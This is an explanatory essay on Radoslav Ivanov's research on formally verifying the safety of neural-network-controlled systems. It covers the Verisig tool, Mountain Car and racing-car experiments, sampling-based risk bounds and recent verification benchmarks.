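# Radoslav Ivanov's case for formal safety guarantees in learning-enabled autonomous systems

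## What is Ivanov's case, and why is testing not enough?

Radoslav Ivanov is a computer scientist who works on mathematically proving that machines controlled by neural networks stay safe. He received his doctorate from the University of Pennsylvania in 2017, stayed there as a postdoctoral fellow through 2021, and has been an assistant professor at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI) in Troy, New York, since January 2022. When the US Air Force's research office gave him an early-career award in July 2025, RPI (2025) quoted him as saying of autonomous technologies that "we still lack the tools to ensure they behave safely when something goes wrong."

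Ivanov's case concerns cyber-physical systems, in which software controls a physical process. He names cars and medical devices as the natural applications of his work. He has done almost all of that work with collaborators, much of it with Rajeev Alur, George Pappas, Insup Lee and James Weimer at Pennsylvania. They hold that when a neural network controls a machine, examining the network alone cannot establish that the machine is safe. That requires analysing the network and the machine together, over every situation the two can get into. Their tool for doing this is Verisig, which they first described in 2018.

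### A car in a corridor

*Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which a small racing car drives itself down a corridor towards a right turn. A laser sensor (LiDAR) measures the distances to the walls. Ten times a second, the *neural network controller* turns those distances into a steering angle. A neural network is a function with many numerical parameters that a training algorithm has tuned. The *plant* is the car, represented by equations that describe how its position, heading and speed change under a given steering angle. An *observation model* gives the sensor readings for each position of the car. Controller and plant form a *closed loop* because steering moves the car, and the movement changes the distances that the network receives a tenth of a second later.

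A *safety property* is a precise statement of what must never happen. In this case, the car must never come within 0.3 m of either wall during a seven-second drive, wherever it starts in a strip 20 cm wide. The strip contains infinitely many starting points, so testing cannot cover them all. The *reachable set* at a given moment contains every state the car could be in after starting somewhere in the strip. If none of these sets touches the forbidden zone along the walls, the car satisfies the safety property from every starting point. *Formal verification* is a mathematical proof about all the paths through these sets, whereas a test run follows only one.

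Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, write the problem as an implication:

x(0) ∈ X₀ ⇒ ψ(x(t)) for all t ≥ 0

Here X₀ is the set of starting states, x(t) is the state at time t, and ψ is the property. The formula has no end time, but the proofs cover only a limited period, which for the car is seven seconds of driving. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug delivery system, points out that tools of this family work only over finite time horizons because their approximation errors compound from step to step.

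### The argument, premise by premise

The case begins with the brittleness of neural networks, whose output can change entirely when their input changes slightly. Researchers have shown this many times with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the network gets them wrong. The introductions reasonably cite this work without arguing the point. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) also cites the crashes of a Tesla and an Uber vehicle that were driving autonomously. The crashes are weaker evidence, because none of the introductions traces either one to a network whose output changed sharply after a small change in input. They show that the stakes are high, but not that brittleness was the cause. The introductions also offer little evidence that brittleness carries over from image classifiers, the source of the best-known adversarial examples, to steering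 controllers. The racing-car study did, however, find some trained controllers that took very different paths from nearly identical starts.

The traditional assurance for a learning algorithm is a bound on its generalization error, the expected gap between its error on training examples and its error on new ones. In the 2018 paper, Ivanov and colleagues argue that such bounds are hard to make tight for networks with thousands of inputs and millions of parameters. This is true of the classical bounds, which have to hold for every network that training might have produced. But it isn't an argument against testing, because once the parameters are fixed, one can estimate the network's failure rate by running it on fresh cases, and the number of parameters doesn't affect that calculation. The case loses little without this claim, which the introductions of the 2020 and 2021 papers leave out.

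Ivanov's central claim is that a safe network does not guarantee a safe vehicle. By 2018 other researchers had built tools that could prove that a network's output stays within a given range whenever its inputs lie within a given range. Suppose such a tool proves that the network steers right whenever the left wall is closer than half a metre. The car can still crash, because the turn may come too late or may swing the car into the opposite wall. Whether it crashes depends on the car's speed and turning circle, which the proof does not cover.

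The introductions state this premise in only a sentence or two, but there are arguments for it. The 2018 paper notes that the existing tools work with piecewise-linear constraints, which cannot express the curved motion of a typical plant. One could train a second network to imitate the plant and analyse that, but it is unclear how facts about the imitation relate to the plant itself. *Verisig 2.0*, a 2021 paper by Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, adds that it is unclear which requirement on the network would ensure a safe closed loop "in general".

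That qualification matters because people have found such a requirement in particular cases. *Vancomycert* describes a method, VerSAILLE, which starts from a control envelope, a rule about which commands are permissible in which states. An engineer first uses a theorem prover to prove that the envelope is safe for the plant. VerSAILLE then derives a requirement for the network from the envelope, and any network that meets it is guaranteed to keep the plant safe, with no time limit. Its developers demonstrated this on benchmarks for aircraft collision avoidance. So a proof about the network alone can complete the safety argument, provided that somebody has already proved the envelope safe for the plant. The premise still holds in a narrower form, in which the plant must be analysed but can be analysed separately from the network.

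From this, Ivanov and his colleagues conclude that one must show every reachable state of the closed loop to be safe. This follows if the aim is a guarantee for every starting state. In their introductions, they state a need to verify but don't really argue that anything less would be inadequate. They don't dismiss testing either. The 2021 paper lists falsification (an automatic search for a case that makes the system fail) and systematic testing among the existing approaches, and they object to neither. They do emphasize a shortcoming of their own line of research, which had mostly handled small systems.

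### Mountain Car

The closest these papers come to an argument against ordinary testing is an experiment on Mountain Car, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward. An underpowered car sits in a valley and has to reach the top of the right-hand hill. Its engine is too weak to climb directly, so it must first back up the left slope to gather momentum. With position p, velocity v and an acceleration command u between −1 and 1, each step obeys

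p(k+1) = p(k) + v(k)

v(k+1) = v(k) + 0.0015 u(k) − 0.0025 cos(3p(k))

The car starts at rest at a random position between −0.6 and −0.4. Each step subtracts 0.1u² from the reward, which discourages heavy use of the engine, and reaching the goal adds 100. By convention, a controller has solved the task if its average reward is above 90 over 100 random runs.

Ivanov and colleagues proposed a stricter standard that requires a reward of at least 90 from *every* starting position. They trained a tiny controller with two hidden layers of 16 neurons each and 337 parameters in total. They then divided the starting positions into 13 slices, because the controller behaves so differently from different starts that the approximations would otherwise become too coarse. Verisig proved the property for 12 of the slices, taking between 8 and 24 minutes for each, but failed to prove it for the slice from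 −0.6 to −0.59.

A failed proof can be a false alarm. Verisig computes an *over-approximation*, a set that contains the true reachable set and may be larger, so the computed set can include low rewards that no actual run produces. In this case the alarm was real, because the car finished with a reward of 88 when it started at exactly −0.6. The 2020 journal article therefore checks the property only for starting positions from −0.59 to −0.4.

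This result is easy to overstate. The car reached the top of the hill and nothing crashed, so the failure was one of performance. A reward of 88 means that the car lost 12 points to thrust, where the standard allows 10. At a maximum of 0.1 points per step, that implies a climb of about 120 steps or more. The bad start is also at the very end of the permitted range, so a tester who began with the two endpoints, as testers commonly do, would have found it in one run.

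Even random testing had a decent chance of finding the failure. The failed slice makes up 5% of the range. If the controller falls short throughout the slice, 100 random starts would hit it about five times on average, with only a 0.6% chance of missing it entirely. If it falls short only in the outermost tenth of the slice, 100 random starts would miss that region about 61% of the time. The papers do not report how wide the region is. Either way, averaging did much to hide the problem, because a handful of runs at 88 barely moves a mean. Judging the controller by its worst run instead would have set a stricter standard without requiring more runs.

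The proof adds a guarantee for the other 95% of the range. Every start between −0.59 and −0.4 scores at least 90, including those between any two positions a tester might try. A finite number of runs can't establish this without further assumptions about how the reward varies between the tested positions. Mountain Car is also unusual in that the equations are the whole system, so there is no physical car that could depart from them. Ivanov and colleagues suggest retraining the network with more episodes that start in the failed slice, since it probably trained on few of them the first time.

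### Guarantees from samples

A defender of testing can do more than try the endpoints, because random sampling provides its own guarantees. Suppose a car completes 3,000 independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of this would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%. So we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. The calculation doesn't require equations for the car or access to the network's internals, and it works equally well whether the network has 337 parameters or a billion.

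But the 0.1% bound holds only for the distribution that produced the runs. If polished glass doors appear in 1% of the sampled corridors but in half of the corridors where the car will later drive, the bound can't be used to predict how often the car will fail there. The bound is also well above zero, and lowering it to one failure in a million runs would take about three million runs without a failure. A proof over reachable sets requires no distribution and covers every start in the stated set, however rare.

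This is an active field, and some of Ivanov's collaborators advocate its methods. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, recommend sampling-based methods as a lightweight alternative for systems too complex for traditional verification. Pappas co-wrote both this survey and the Verisig papers. In conformal prediction, each run gets a score for how badly it went. If 1,000 runs come independently from the same distribution, the last is as likely as any other to be the worst, so the chance that it turns out worse than all 999 before it is at most one in a thousand. Lindemann and colleagues acknowledge that statistical verification checks all but a chosen fraction of possible behaviours, whereas exhaustive verification checks them all.

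Ivanov has published guarantees of this kind himself. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022), which he wrote with Matthew Cleaveland, Lars Lindemann and Pappas, estimates from sampled runs how badly a system is likely to miss its safety requirement. Each run gets a score for how much room it left, which for the car is its smallest clearance from the walls beyond the required distance. A negative score means a violation. The paper flips the sign, so that larger numbers are worse, and computes the value-at-risk at the 90% level, the number that 90% of runs do not exceed. If that number is negative, at least 90% of runs kept the required distance. The paper also uses the conditional value-at-risk, which averages over the worst tenth of the runs and so reflects how severe the worst cases are.

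A finite sample could flatter the controller, so the method adds a safety margin. With N runs and a permitted error probability δ, it reads the estimate off at the level 0.9 + c instead of 0.9, where

c = √( ln(π²N² / 3δ) / 2N )

The car analysis used 50,000 runs for each controller and each sensor model, with 95% confidence. That makes c about 0.016, so the reported bound on the 90th percentile is in effect the 91.6th percentile.

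In these results, the assurance depended heavily on the distribution. With an idealised laser sensor, all six controllers passed, with values-at-risk between −0.09 and −0.04. Two other sensors were then simulated, one that loses five of its 21 readings for the whole run and one that a neural network had learned to imitate from real recordings. Under both, all six controllers had positive values, which means that the 90% assurance was gone. The controller that ranked best with the idealised sensor ranked worst with the learned one. In a second experiment, with an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline, the ranking was more consistent. Controllers that were riskier in a simplified model were also riskier in a detailed physics simulator.

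Cleaveland and colleagues also prove a theorem meant to transfer a risk estimate from one system to another. If the paths of the two systems never differ by more than Δ, the risk rises by at most Δ. The theorem is sound but not much help on the car. Even a refined version that treats the path difference as random gave bounds on value-at-risk for the learned sensor that were 12 to 21 times the measured values. The paper describes the bounds as "a bit larger", which understates the gap.

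So Ivanov cannot think that only exhaustive proof counts. The 2022 paper presents the choice as a trade-off in which sampling saves computation but requires the ability to collect data. Its review of earlier work says that formal methods for closed loops often assume full knowledge of the system, leave out randomness, and are conservative and computationally demanding. Ivanov published that description four years after the first Verisig paper, and it fits Verisig. The 2022 paper also counts the yes-or-no answer of existing verification techniques as a drawback, because it does not distinguish a car that stays well clear of the wall from one that skirts it.

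Ivanov seems to treat proof and sampling as tools for different situations. Proof suits a system whose equations are known and manageable, especially where a rare starting state could be disastrous or where nobody knows how likely each starting state is. Sampling suits systems that are too large or too random for proof, provided the test conditions resemble the conditions of use. He also does not rely only on checks before deployment. In the abstract of a September 2022 talk, *Safe autonomy within reach*, he paired Verisig with software that monitors a system while it runs, and his example was a detector for critical drops in a patient's oxygen during surgery.

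## How does Verisig prove a closed loop safe, and how large a system can it handle?

By 2018 engineers already had programs for computing the reachable sets of physical systems. One of them, Flow*, works on *hybrid systems*, models that combine continuous motion with jumps between discrete modes. In a room with a thermostat, for example, the temperature follows one equation while the heater runs and another while it is off, and the thermostat causes the jumps. A neural network is a formula that turns inputs into outputs, with no continuous motion. Verisig rewrites the network as a hybrid system so that Flow* can analyze the controller and the plant as one system.

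### From neurons to equations of motion

A neuron forms a weighted sum x of its inputs and applies a fixed curve to it. Verisig handles networks whose curve is the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which rises in an S shape from 0 to 1, or its close relative tanh. It doesn't handle the ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and which is probably the most common choice in practice. The sigmoid has the convenient property that its slope depends only on its height:

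σ′(x) = σ(x)(1 − σ(x))

Equations of motion have the same form, since they give a rate of change in terms of the current state. But x is not a time. In the 2018 paper, Ivanov and colleagues therefore introduce an artificial time t and define

g(t, x) = 1/(1 + e^(−xt))

At t = 0 this equals 0.5, whatever x is. From there it moves according to

dg/dt = x g (1 − g)

and at t = 1 it has reached σ(x). With x = 2, for example, g starts at 0.5, climbs at an initial rate of 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, slows down and arrives at 0.881, which is σ(2). If x could be anything between 1 and 2, then g could arrive anywhere between 0.731 and 0.881, and finding that range is the kind of problem Flow* solves. The values along the way have no meaning for the network.

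Each layer of the network becomes a mode, in which every neuron's g evolves for one unit of artificial time. A jump then applies the next layer's weights to the resulting values, stores the sums as the new x's, and resets every g to 0.5 and the clock to zero. A network with L layers of N neurons needs L + 1 modes and 2N variables, because each neuron has one variable for g and one for x. For instance, two hidden layers of 64 neurons with a linear output layer give four modes and 128 variables. After the last jump, the system holds a command, such as a steering angle, and the plant moves under it until the next one is due. The plant's clock stops while the network's runs, so the model treats the network's calculation as instantaneous.

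This translation is exact. Approximation enters only when Flow* computes the reachable sets.

For a network with one hidden layer, Ivanov and his co-authors proved that whether the outputs stay within given limits is decidable, under mild conditions on the parameters and input ranges. This means that some algorithm always gives the right answer in finite time. They proved the same for deeper networks on the condition that Schanuel's conjecture, which concerns algebraic relations between numbers and their exponentials, is true. The conjecture is still open, and D'Aquino and Eterović had to assume it in *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (November 2026) to prove a result about exponential polynomials. It matters little for Verisig, because both results concern the network alone. Once a plant is attached, the question is undecidable in general, even for hybrid systems with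 linear equations, so all tools of this kind over-approximate.

### Taylor models

Following the artificial motion of every neuron is slow. The 2020 journal article by Ivanov and colleagues replaces it with a *Taylor model*, a polynomial that approximates a function, together with an interval that bounds the error. Their worked example has two uncertain starting values, x₁ between 0 and 0.1 and x₂ between −0.1 and 0.5, and a measurement

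y = 2x₁² + 3x₂² − 0.4x₁x₂ + x₁ + [−0.01, 0.01]

Adding up the smallest and largest values of each term puts y between −0.03 and 0.884. A neuron then computes σ(0.2y + 0.1), so the number z that goes into its sigmoid lies between 0.094 and 0.2768. The midpoint of that range is 0.1854, and no z is more than 0.0914 away from it. Around the midpoint, the second-order Taylor polynomial is

σ(z) ≈ 0.5462 + 0.2479(z − 0.1854) − 0.0115(z − 0.1854)²

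Taylor's theorem bounds the error by means of the third derivative, which between the midpoint and the upper end is at most 0.1208 in size. The error there is no more than

0.1208 × 0.0914³ / 3! ≈ 0.000015

In the lower half of the range, the third derivative is slightly larger and the bound is 0.000016. Since the neuron's output varies by about 0.045 over the whole range, the polynomial is accurate to about one part in 3,000. A higher-order polynomial would be more accurate.

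Most of the neuron's output error in this example comes from the measurement. Its uncertainty of ±0.01 contributes about 0.2 × 0.2479 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005, some thirty times what the neuron adds itself. Accumulated errors carry through every later layer and every later second of driving.

A Taylor model does preserve the dependence on x₁ and x₂. If two neurons both output x₁ and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always zero. A method that tracks only each output's range, 0 to 0.1, would give a range of −0.1 to 0.1 for the difference, whereas with polynomials the two terms cancel. This matters most for a controller with many related inputs, such as the racing car's laser distances, which all depend on the car's position.

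### Why the starting set has to be cut up

The computed set still grows over time, because each step begins with a set that is already somewhat too large. Part of this growth, known as the wrapping effect, is geometric. If a square turns by 45 degrees and the tool encloses it in an upright box, the box has twice the area, and ten such turns would multiply the area by about a thousand. Jumps also make the computation harder. When the set of possible car positions is large, a given laser ray may hit one wall from some positions and another wall from others, and Verisig has to follow each possibility separately. In a benchmark with a quadrotor (a small drone) whose controller picks from a short list of commands, the number of branches can grow exponentially with the number of control steps.

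A smaller starting set delays all this, so Ivanov and his colleagues cut up the starting sets by hand, as they did for Mountain Car. The drone needed 16 pieces and the racing car 40, each half a centimetre wide. The pieces are independent, so many computers can share the work. But the number of pieces multiplies with each added dimension, so cutting four quantities into 20 intervals each gives 160,000 pieces. The choice of which quantity to cut also matters. In a cruise-control benchmark, uncertainty about speed inflated the computed sets far more than uncertainty about position did, although the true sets barely differed.

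That benchmark shows most clearly how much time Taylor models saved. A car follows another that brakes suddenly, and for five seconds the following car must stay back at least 10 m plus the distance it would travel in 1.4 seconds at its current speed. The controller has three hidden layers of 20 neurons. The first version of Verisig took over nine hours for each of 20 pieces, while the Taylor version took about 25 minutes for each, or a little over eight hours for all 20. On the racing car, the Taylor version took less than an hour for every piece, while the first version took more than a day for some.

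Ivanov and colleagues also compared Verisig with an approach that encodes the network as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. This approach replaces each sigmoid with about 100 straight segments, each with its own yes-or-no variable. For small networks it was about as fast as Verisig's Taylor models. But the solver may have to search through combinations of those variables, and its running time grew exponentially with the number of layers. Verisig's grew only linearly, because each layer repeats the same computation. For both methods, running time grew faster than layer width. The widest networks had two layers of 1,000 neurons each and more than a million parameters.

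That last figure comes from a comparison that left out the plant and measured how long it takes to push one set through the network, so it doesn't show how large a system Verisig can prove safe. Seven seconds of driving at ten commands a second requires 70 passes, and each starts with the errors of the one before.

### Verisig 2.0

Verisig 2.0, the 2021 version, limits the growth of the error interval with two techniques that other researchers had developed for physical systems. *Preconditioning* rotates the coordinates before each layer so that the set lies along the axes, where a box fits it closely. *Shrink wrapping* deals with error intervals that become large anyway. Once the interval exceeds 0.000001 and also exceeds 1% of the set's total range, the tool replaces the Taylor model with a slightly larger one that has no error interval. Because the new set is entirely in polynomial form,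 errors build up more slowly afterwards. Verisig 2.0 can also process all the neurons in a layer at once, since none of them depends on the others.

These are some of the running times that Ivanov and colleagues report, in seconds:

| System | Hidden layers | Earlier Verisig | Verisig 2.0, 1 core | Verisig 2.0, 40 cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 2 × 16 | 33 | 52 | 48 |
| Mountain Car | 2 × 200 | no proof | 4,311 | 1,241 |
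| Three-variable test system | 3 × 100 | 1,063 | 196 | 51 |
| Quadrotor | 2 × 20 | 703 | 697 | 636 |
| Racing car | 2 × 64 | 52,021 | 3,654 | 3,411 |

The paper highlights a speed-up of up to 21 times over the earlier Verisig. That figure comes from the three-variable system, with the new version running on 40 cores and the earlier one, which cannot run in parallel, on one. On a single core, the new version is about five times faster. The racing car result is more impressive because verification time fell from over 14 hours to about one hour on a single core. Better approximation therefore accounts for nearly all of that gain. However, the proof covers only half a centimetre of starting positions.

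Whether a proof succeeds matters more than how quickly it runs. Across 17 combinations of system and controller, Verisig 2.0 proved the property in 16 and the earlier version in 11. Of two tools from other groups, ReachNN* proved it in nine of the 13 cases on which Verisig's developers could run it, and NNV proved it in none. Verisig's developers chose the benchmarks and ran the comparison, so the ranking deserves some caution, but their selection alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. The largest controller in a successful proof had 400 neurons and about 41,000 parameters.

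### What the tools can do in 2026

Developers of such tools run them on shared benchmarks and the same hardware in ARCH-COMP, a friendly annual competition. Verisig took part in earlier rounds but not in the latest one. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes that round, in which the four participants were CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach still handle the plant in ways similar to Verisig's. CROWN-Reach runs Flow* on it, and JuliaReach uses Taylor models.

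CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach have since each proved the five-second cruise-control braking scenario safe in between 0.5 and 3.2 seconds, for the full 20 m range of starting positions and a wider range of speeds than Verisig's. The comparison isn't exact, because the hardware differs and the 2026 report describes the network as having five layers of 20 neurons. But neither difference could plausibly explain a drop from eight hours to three seconds.

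Together, the tools proved or refuted the specifications of ten of the twelve benchmarks. The controller for a model aeroplane violated its specification, and three tools found a violating flight within seven seconds. The ten include an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark only in a simplified form, in which the pilot always reacts in one fixed way. CORA took 33 seconds to verify a drone with twelve state variables. For the same drone, CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour, and JuliaReach could not prove the property for the full starting set.

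The two remaining benchmarks are a spacecraft docking manoeuvre and a pole balanced on a moving cart. The docking benchmark has simple equations of motion and a modest controller of 512 neurons, but its safety rule is nonlinear because the permitted speed depends on the distance to the target. No tool has verified it for the full starting set. In the cart benchmark, the controller acts 50 times a second, and the error can grow with each action. CORA proved it safe only after shrinking the starting range to 40% in each of four dimensions, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume.

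These controllers are all small, with fewer than a thousand neurons and no more than five hidden layers. The benchmarks and nearly all the verdicts are the same as in 2025. The main change is that JuliaReach became faster, cutting one double-pendulum proof from 40 minutes to 14. A separate competition, VNN-COMP, covers networks in isolation, some of which are larger. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* notes that memory is a limit there too, and proposes breaking such proofs into smaller ones.

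How a developer trains the controller can affect verification time as much as the choice of tool does. In one benchmark, a robot must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, using either of two controllers of the same size. One was trained on individual states, the usual method, and CORA took 412 seconds to verify it. The other was trained on whole sets of states, which tends to make a network's behaviour smoother, and CORA took 2.3 seconds.

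### Proofs that last longer than a few seconds

A proof that the car is safe for seven seconds doesn't cover what happens after that. Running the tool for longer doesn't help, because the set of states it computes eventually touches the walls, even if the car could never hit them.

Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, offer a way around this for tracks built from five kinds of segment: straights, left and right turns, and sharp left and right turns. They train a separate small controller for each kind and define an entry region and an exit region for every segment, which an algorithm proposes from simulated drives. Verisig then has to prove that a car starting anywhere in the entry region reaches the exit region without crashing. If it does, and every exit region leads into the entry region of whatever segment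 comes next, the car will safely complete a sequence of segments of any length and order. The method borrows from a classical technique for proving programs correct one part at a time.

The car uses another neural network to recognise from the laser distances which segment it is in. That network can be wrong. If the corner lies beyond the sensor's range, a sharp turn looks just like a straight. Ivanov and colleagues therefore don't assume that the prediction is right, and their proof covers the moments when the car is using the wrong controller. The proof is limited to the five segments, so it doesn't apply to a corridor that bends at some other angle.

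Instead of using segments, others look for an *inductive invariant*, a set of states that includes every starting state and no unsafe one, and that the system cannot leave in a single step. A proof about one step therefore covers unlimited time. In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Zhou and Tripakis divide that proof into smaller parts. In their case studies, this cut verification time to seconds for problems that had taken hours or given no result. But in the 2021 paper on track segments, Ivanov and colleagues warn that finding an inductive invariant can be intractable when a system has many state variables and its controller has many parameters.

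The VerSAILLE method, which checks a network against a rule already proved safe, avoids the time limit in a similar way. Samuel Teuber, Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced it in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024). For example, a car approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s needs 40 m to stop if it can brake at 5 m/s². A suitable rule would let the car keep its speed only if it will still have room to stop when the next command comes. A car that obeys the rule can always stop safely by braking fully, so the safety guarantee has no time limit.

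Finding and proving the rule takes expertise and a plant simple enough to reason about. The check can also reject a safe controller, because the rule can be stricter than necessary. For braking in a straight line, the rule is a simple formula from school physics, but for the racing car it is harder to see what the rule would be. The safe steering angles depend on the car's position and heading, while the network receives only distances to the walls.

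## What happens when sensors and models are wrong?

The racing car steers by laser distances, and Verisig's proof relies on equations that predict those distances. In their 2020 case study, Ivanov and colleagues wanted to find out how detailed a laser scan the tool could handle, and whether a controller that passed verification would keep a real car from hitting the walls of a real corridor. The two main challenges they identified were scalability and the *sim-to-real gap*, the difference between how a system behaves in its model and in the world.

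### What each laser ray adds

The task is the seven-second drive described earlier, in which the car, a tenth of normal size, must stay at least 0.3 m from the walls. A full scan has 1,081 rays spread over 270 degrees. If a wall is d metres away and a ray leaves the car at an angle φ from the shortest line to that wall, the observation model predicts a reading of

d / cos φ

With the wall 0.75 m away, turning the car by one degree changes the reading at φ = 10° by about 2 mm and the reading at φ = 80° by nearly half a metre. For rays almost parallel to a wall, slight uncertainty about the car's heading therefore makes the network's input very uncertain.

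Near a turn, up to four walls are in range, and Verisig has to treat each wall that a ray might hit as a separate case. If ten rays could each hit either of two walls, there are up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so the work can grow exponentially with the number of rays. Many of these combinations are geometrically impossible because the rays fan out in order, so once one ray clears a corner, its neighbours on the far side do too. In the experiments, the starting pieces were at most half a centimetre wide, which kept the average between 1.3 and 3 paths per piece.

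The team trained 16 controllers, each with two hidden layers:

| Laser rays | Neurons per layer | Controllers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 64 | 6 | 5 verified |
| 21 | 128 | 6 | 5 verified |
| 41 | 64 | 1 | 98 of 100 pieces verified |
| 41 | 128 | 1 | no proof |
| 61 | 64 and 128 | 2 | no proof |

The team stopped verification on two parts of the 41-ray controller's starting range after 24 hours, so the proof does not cover the whole range. Ivanov and colleagues put the limit at around 40 rays and 128 neurons per layer, but no controller with both passed verification. Even 41 rays are less than 4% of a full scan.

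The networks took up only 5% to 20% of the running time. The car and its sensor took up the rest, so analysing the networks faster would have saved little time. The team could not encode the laser model in any other tool. When Ivanov offered the car as a shared benchmark for 2020, forum member ttj suggested in *2020 Benchmark Proposal* that it be left out that year because probably nobody but the Verisig team could analyse it.

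### Twelve controllers in a real corridor

The team then put the twelve 21-ray controllers on the physical car. Each drove ten times in a corridor with most of its reflective surfaces covered, and ten times in the same corridor unmodified. The corridor had the same dimensions as the one in the proofs. DDPG and TD3 are the two reinforcement-learning algorithms that produced the controllers, TD3 being a later refinement of DDPG. These are the runs in which the car did not hit a wall:

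| Controllers | Surfaces covered | Unmodified |
|---|---|---|
| 6 verified, trained with TD3 | 55 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| 4 verified, trained with DDPG | 35 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| 2 not verified, trained with DDPG | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| All 12 | 109 of 120 (91%) | 72 of 120 (60%) |

The laser caused the additional crashes. A shiny surface can deflect a beam so that it never returns, which makes a wall look like open space in the reading. When the team had tested the sensor with the car standing still, over 90% of the rays that returned were within 5 cm of the prediction. The observation model was therefore fairly accurate for those rays, but it did not account for missing ones. Covering the surfaces did not entirely eliminate the missing rays, and the team blames them for the crashes in the covered corridor as well.

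These crashes do not contradict Verisig's proofs, which guarantee that the car stays clear of the walls only if the sensor reads what the equations predict. In the corridor, the readings sometimes differed from those predictions. Checking more starting positions would not have exposed the problem, because the same wrong equations would have applied to all of them.

In the covered corridor, the two controllers that failed verification did at least as well as the ten that passed, so the table doesn't support Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion that verification correlates strongly with safe performance there. In the unmodified corridor, the verified controllers did better overall, but only because six of them were trained with TD3. Among those trained with DDPG, the verified ones were safe in 35% of runs and the unverified ones in 40%. Two unverified controllers are too few to establish whether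 verification correlates with safe performance. The runs also used a weaker safety standard than the proofs, since a car that passed 5 cm from a wall counted as safe.

The study is more convincing on how to repair the model. The team deleted five random rays around the turn in the simulator, copying a scan that had led to a crash. Four controllers then stayed safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of simulated runs. On the real car in the unmodified corridor, the same four had stayed safe in zero, four, nine and nine runs out of ten. But the team could not train a controller that coped with the missing rays. Adding random noise to the measurements during training, a standard remedy, was not enough because a lost ray can change a reading by metres.

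### Putting a number on the network's errors

In the racing car, a single network does everything from reading the laser to steering. More commonly, a network extracts something simple from the raw data, such as the car's position in its lane, and passes it to conventional software. That software consists of an estimator, which works out the state of the machine, and a controller. Both come with guarantees that depend on assumptions about their inputs, for instance that errors stay below some limit or follow a known distribution. Ivanov points out in *Neuro-Symbolic Bridge*, the abstract of a US National Science Foundation grant that runs from 2024 to 2027, that a network's errors may not satisfy these assumptions.

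The University of Florida's *Ruchkin Works to Make Cyber-Physical Systems Safer and More Predictable* gives sudden sun glare as an example. An estimator that averages over many frames can cancel errors in random directions, but glare may cause errors in the same direction in every frame. Ivanov and Ivan Ruchkin of Florida, who share the grant, plan to adjust networks so that the networks' errors fit the assumptions made in later stages, even if this makes the networks somewhat less accurate.

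Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, take the network as it is and measure its errors. Ivanov and Ruchkin supervised the work together. They write the system as

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k))

y(k) = g(x(k)) + v(k)

u(k) = h(y(k))

Here x is the state, u the command, f the plant and h the controller. The network should output g(x), such as the car's position, but it outputs y, which differs from g(x) by an error v. The model therefore doesn't need to include the camera or the millions of possible images. If one can bound v, Verisig can do the rest of the verification.

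The bound comes from conformal prediction, the ranking argument described earlier. Here a run's score is the largest error the network made during it. With 1,500 recorded runs and a permitted failure rate α of 5%, the formula ⌈(N+1)(1−α)⌉ gives 1,426, so the bound is the 1,426th-smallest score, which is also the 75th-largest. At least 95% of new runs will stay below it.

A single bound for the whole run is looser than necessary in some states, because the network is much less accurate in others. Images blur at high speed, and laser beams go astray at particular angles to a surface. Waite and colleagues divide the states into M regions and give each its own bound, with a permitted failure rate of α/M. With seven regions, that rate is 0.71%, so each region's bound is the tenth-largest of the 1,500 scores. More regions fit the pattern of errors more closely, but each bound must then meet a lower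 permitted failure rate. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and mutates the best candidates, chooses the borders. It gives extra weight to errors early in a run because they have the most time to grow.

Verisig then computes reachable sets X(k) that allow for every error within the bounds. The theorem says

P( x(k) ∈ X(k) for all k from 0 to T ) ≥ 1 − α

The car can leave these sets only if some error exceeds its bound, which happens in at most a fraction α of runs. The guarantee is therefore now probabilistic rather than absolute. At α = 5%, up to one run in twenty may fall outside the proof, though the car would not necessarily crash. The number of runs used to set the bounds limits how small α can be. With 1,500 runs and seven regions, the guarantee cannot exceed about 99.5%, and guaranteeing at most one failure in a million would take about seven million runs.

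The test case was Mountain Car with a camera. A network estimated the car's position from images of 400 × 600 pixels, while the controller received the exact velocity. The method used for comparison, published by Cleaveland, Lee, Pappas and Lindemann in 2024, gives each moment of the run its own bound. With seven regions, the widest reachable set measured 0.115 on a track 1.8 long, against 0.225 for the time-based method. But each starting piece took about five times as long to verify, 5,249 seconds instead of 1,044, because a set that straddles a border between regions splits into branches that Verisig must follow separately.

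The margin shrank when the same group repeated the comparison in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025). They used more runs to tune the time-based method, and its widest set fell to 0.177. They also returned to the racing car, with 21 rays and a different design. A network and a filter estimate how far the car is from its ideal line, and a simple rule steers fully left or fully right. The starting area is now 20 cm by 1 m, and the drive lasts five seconds.

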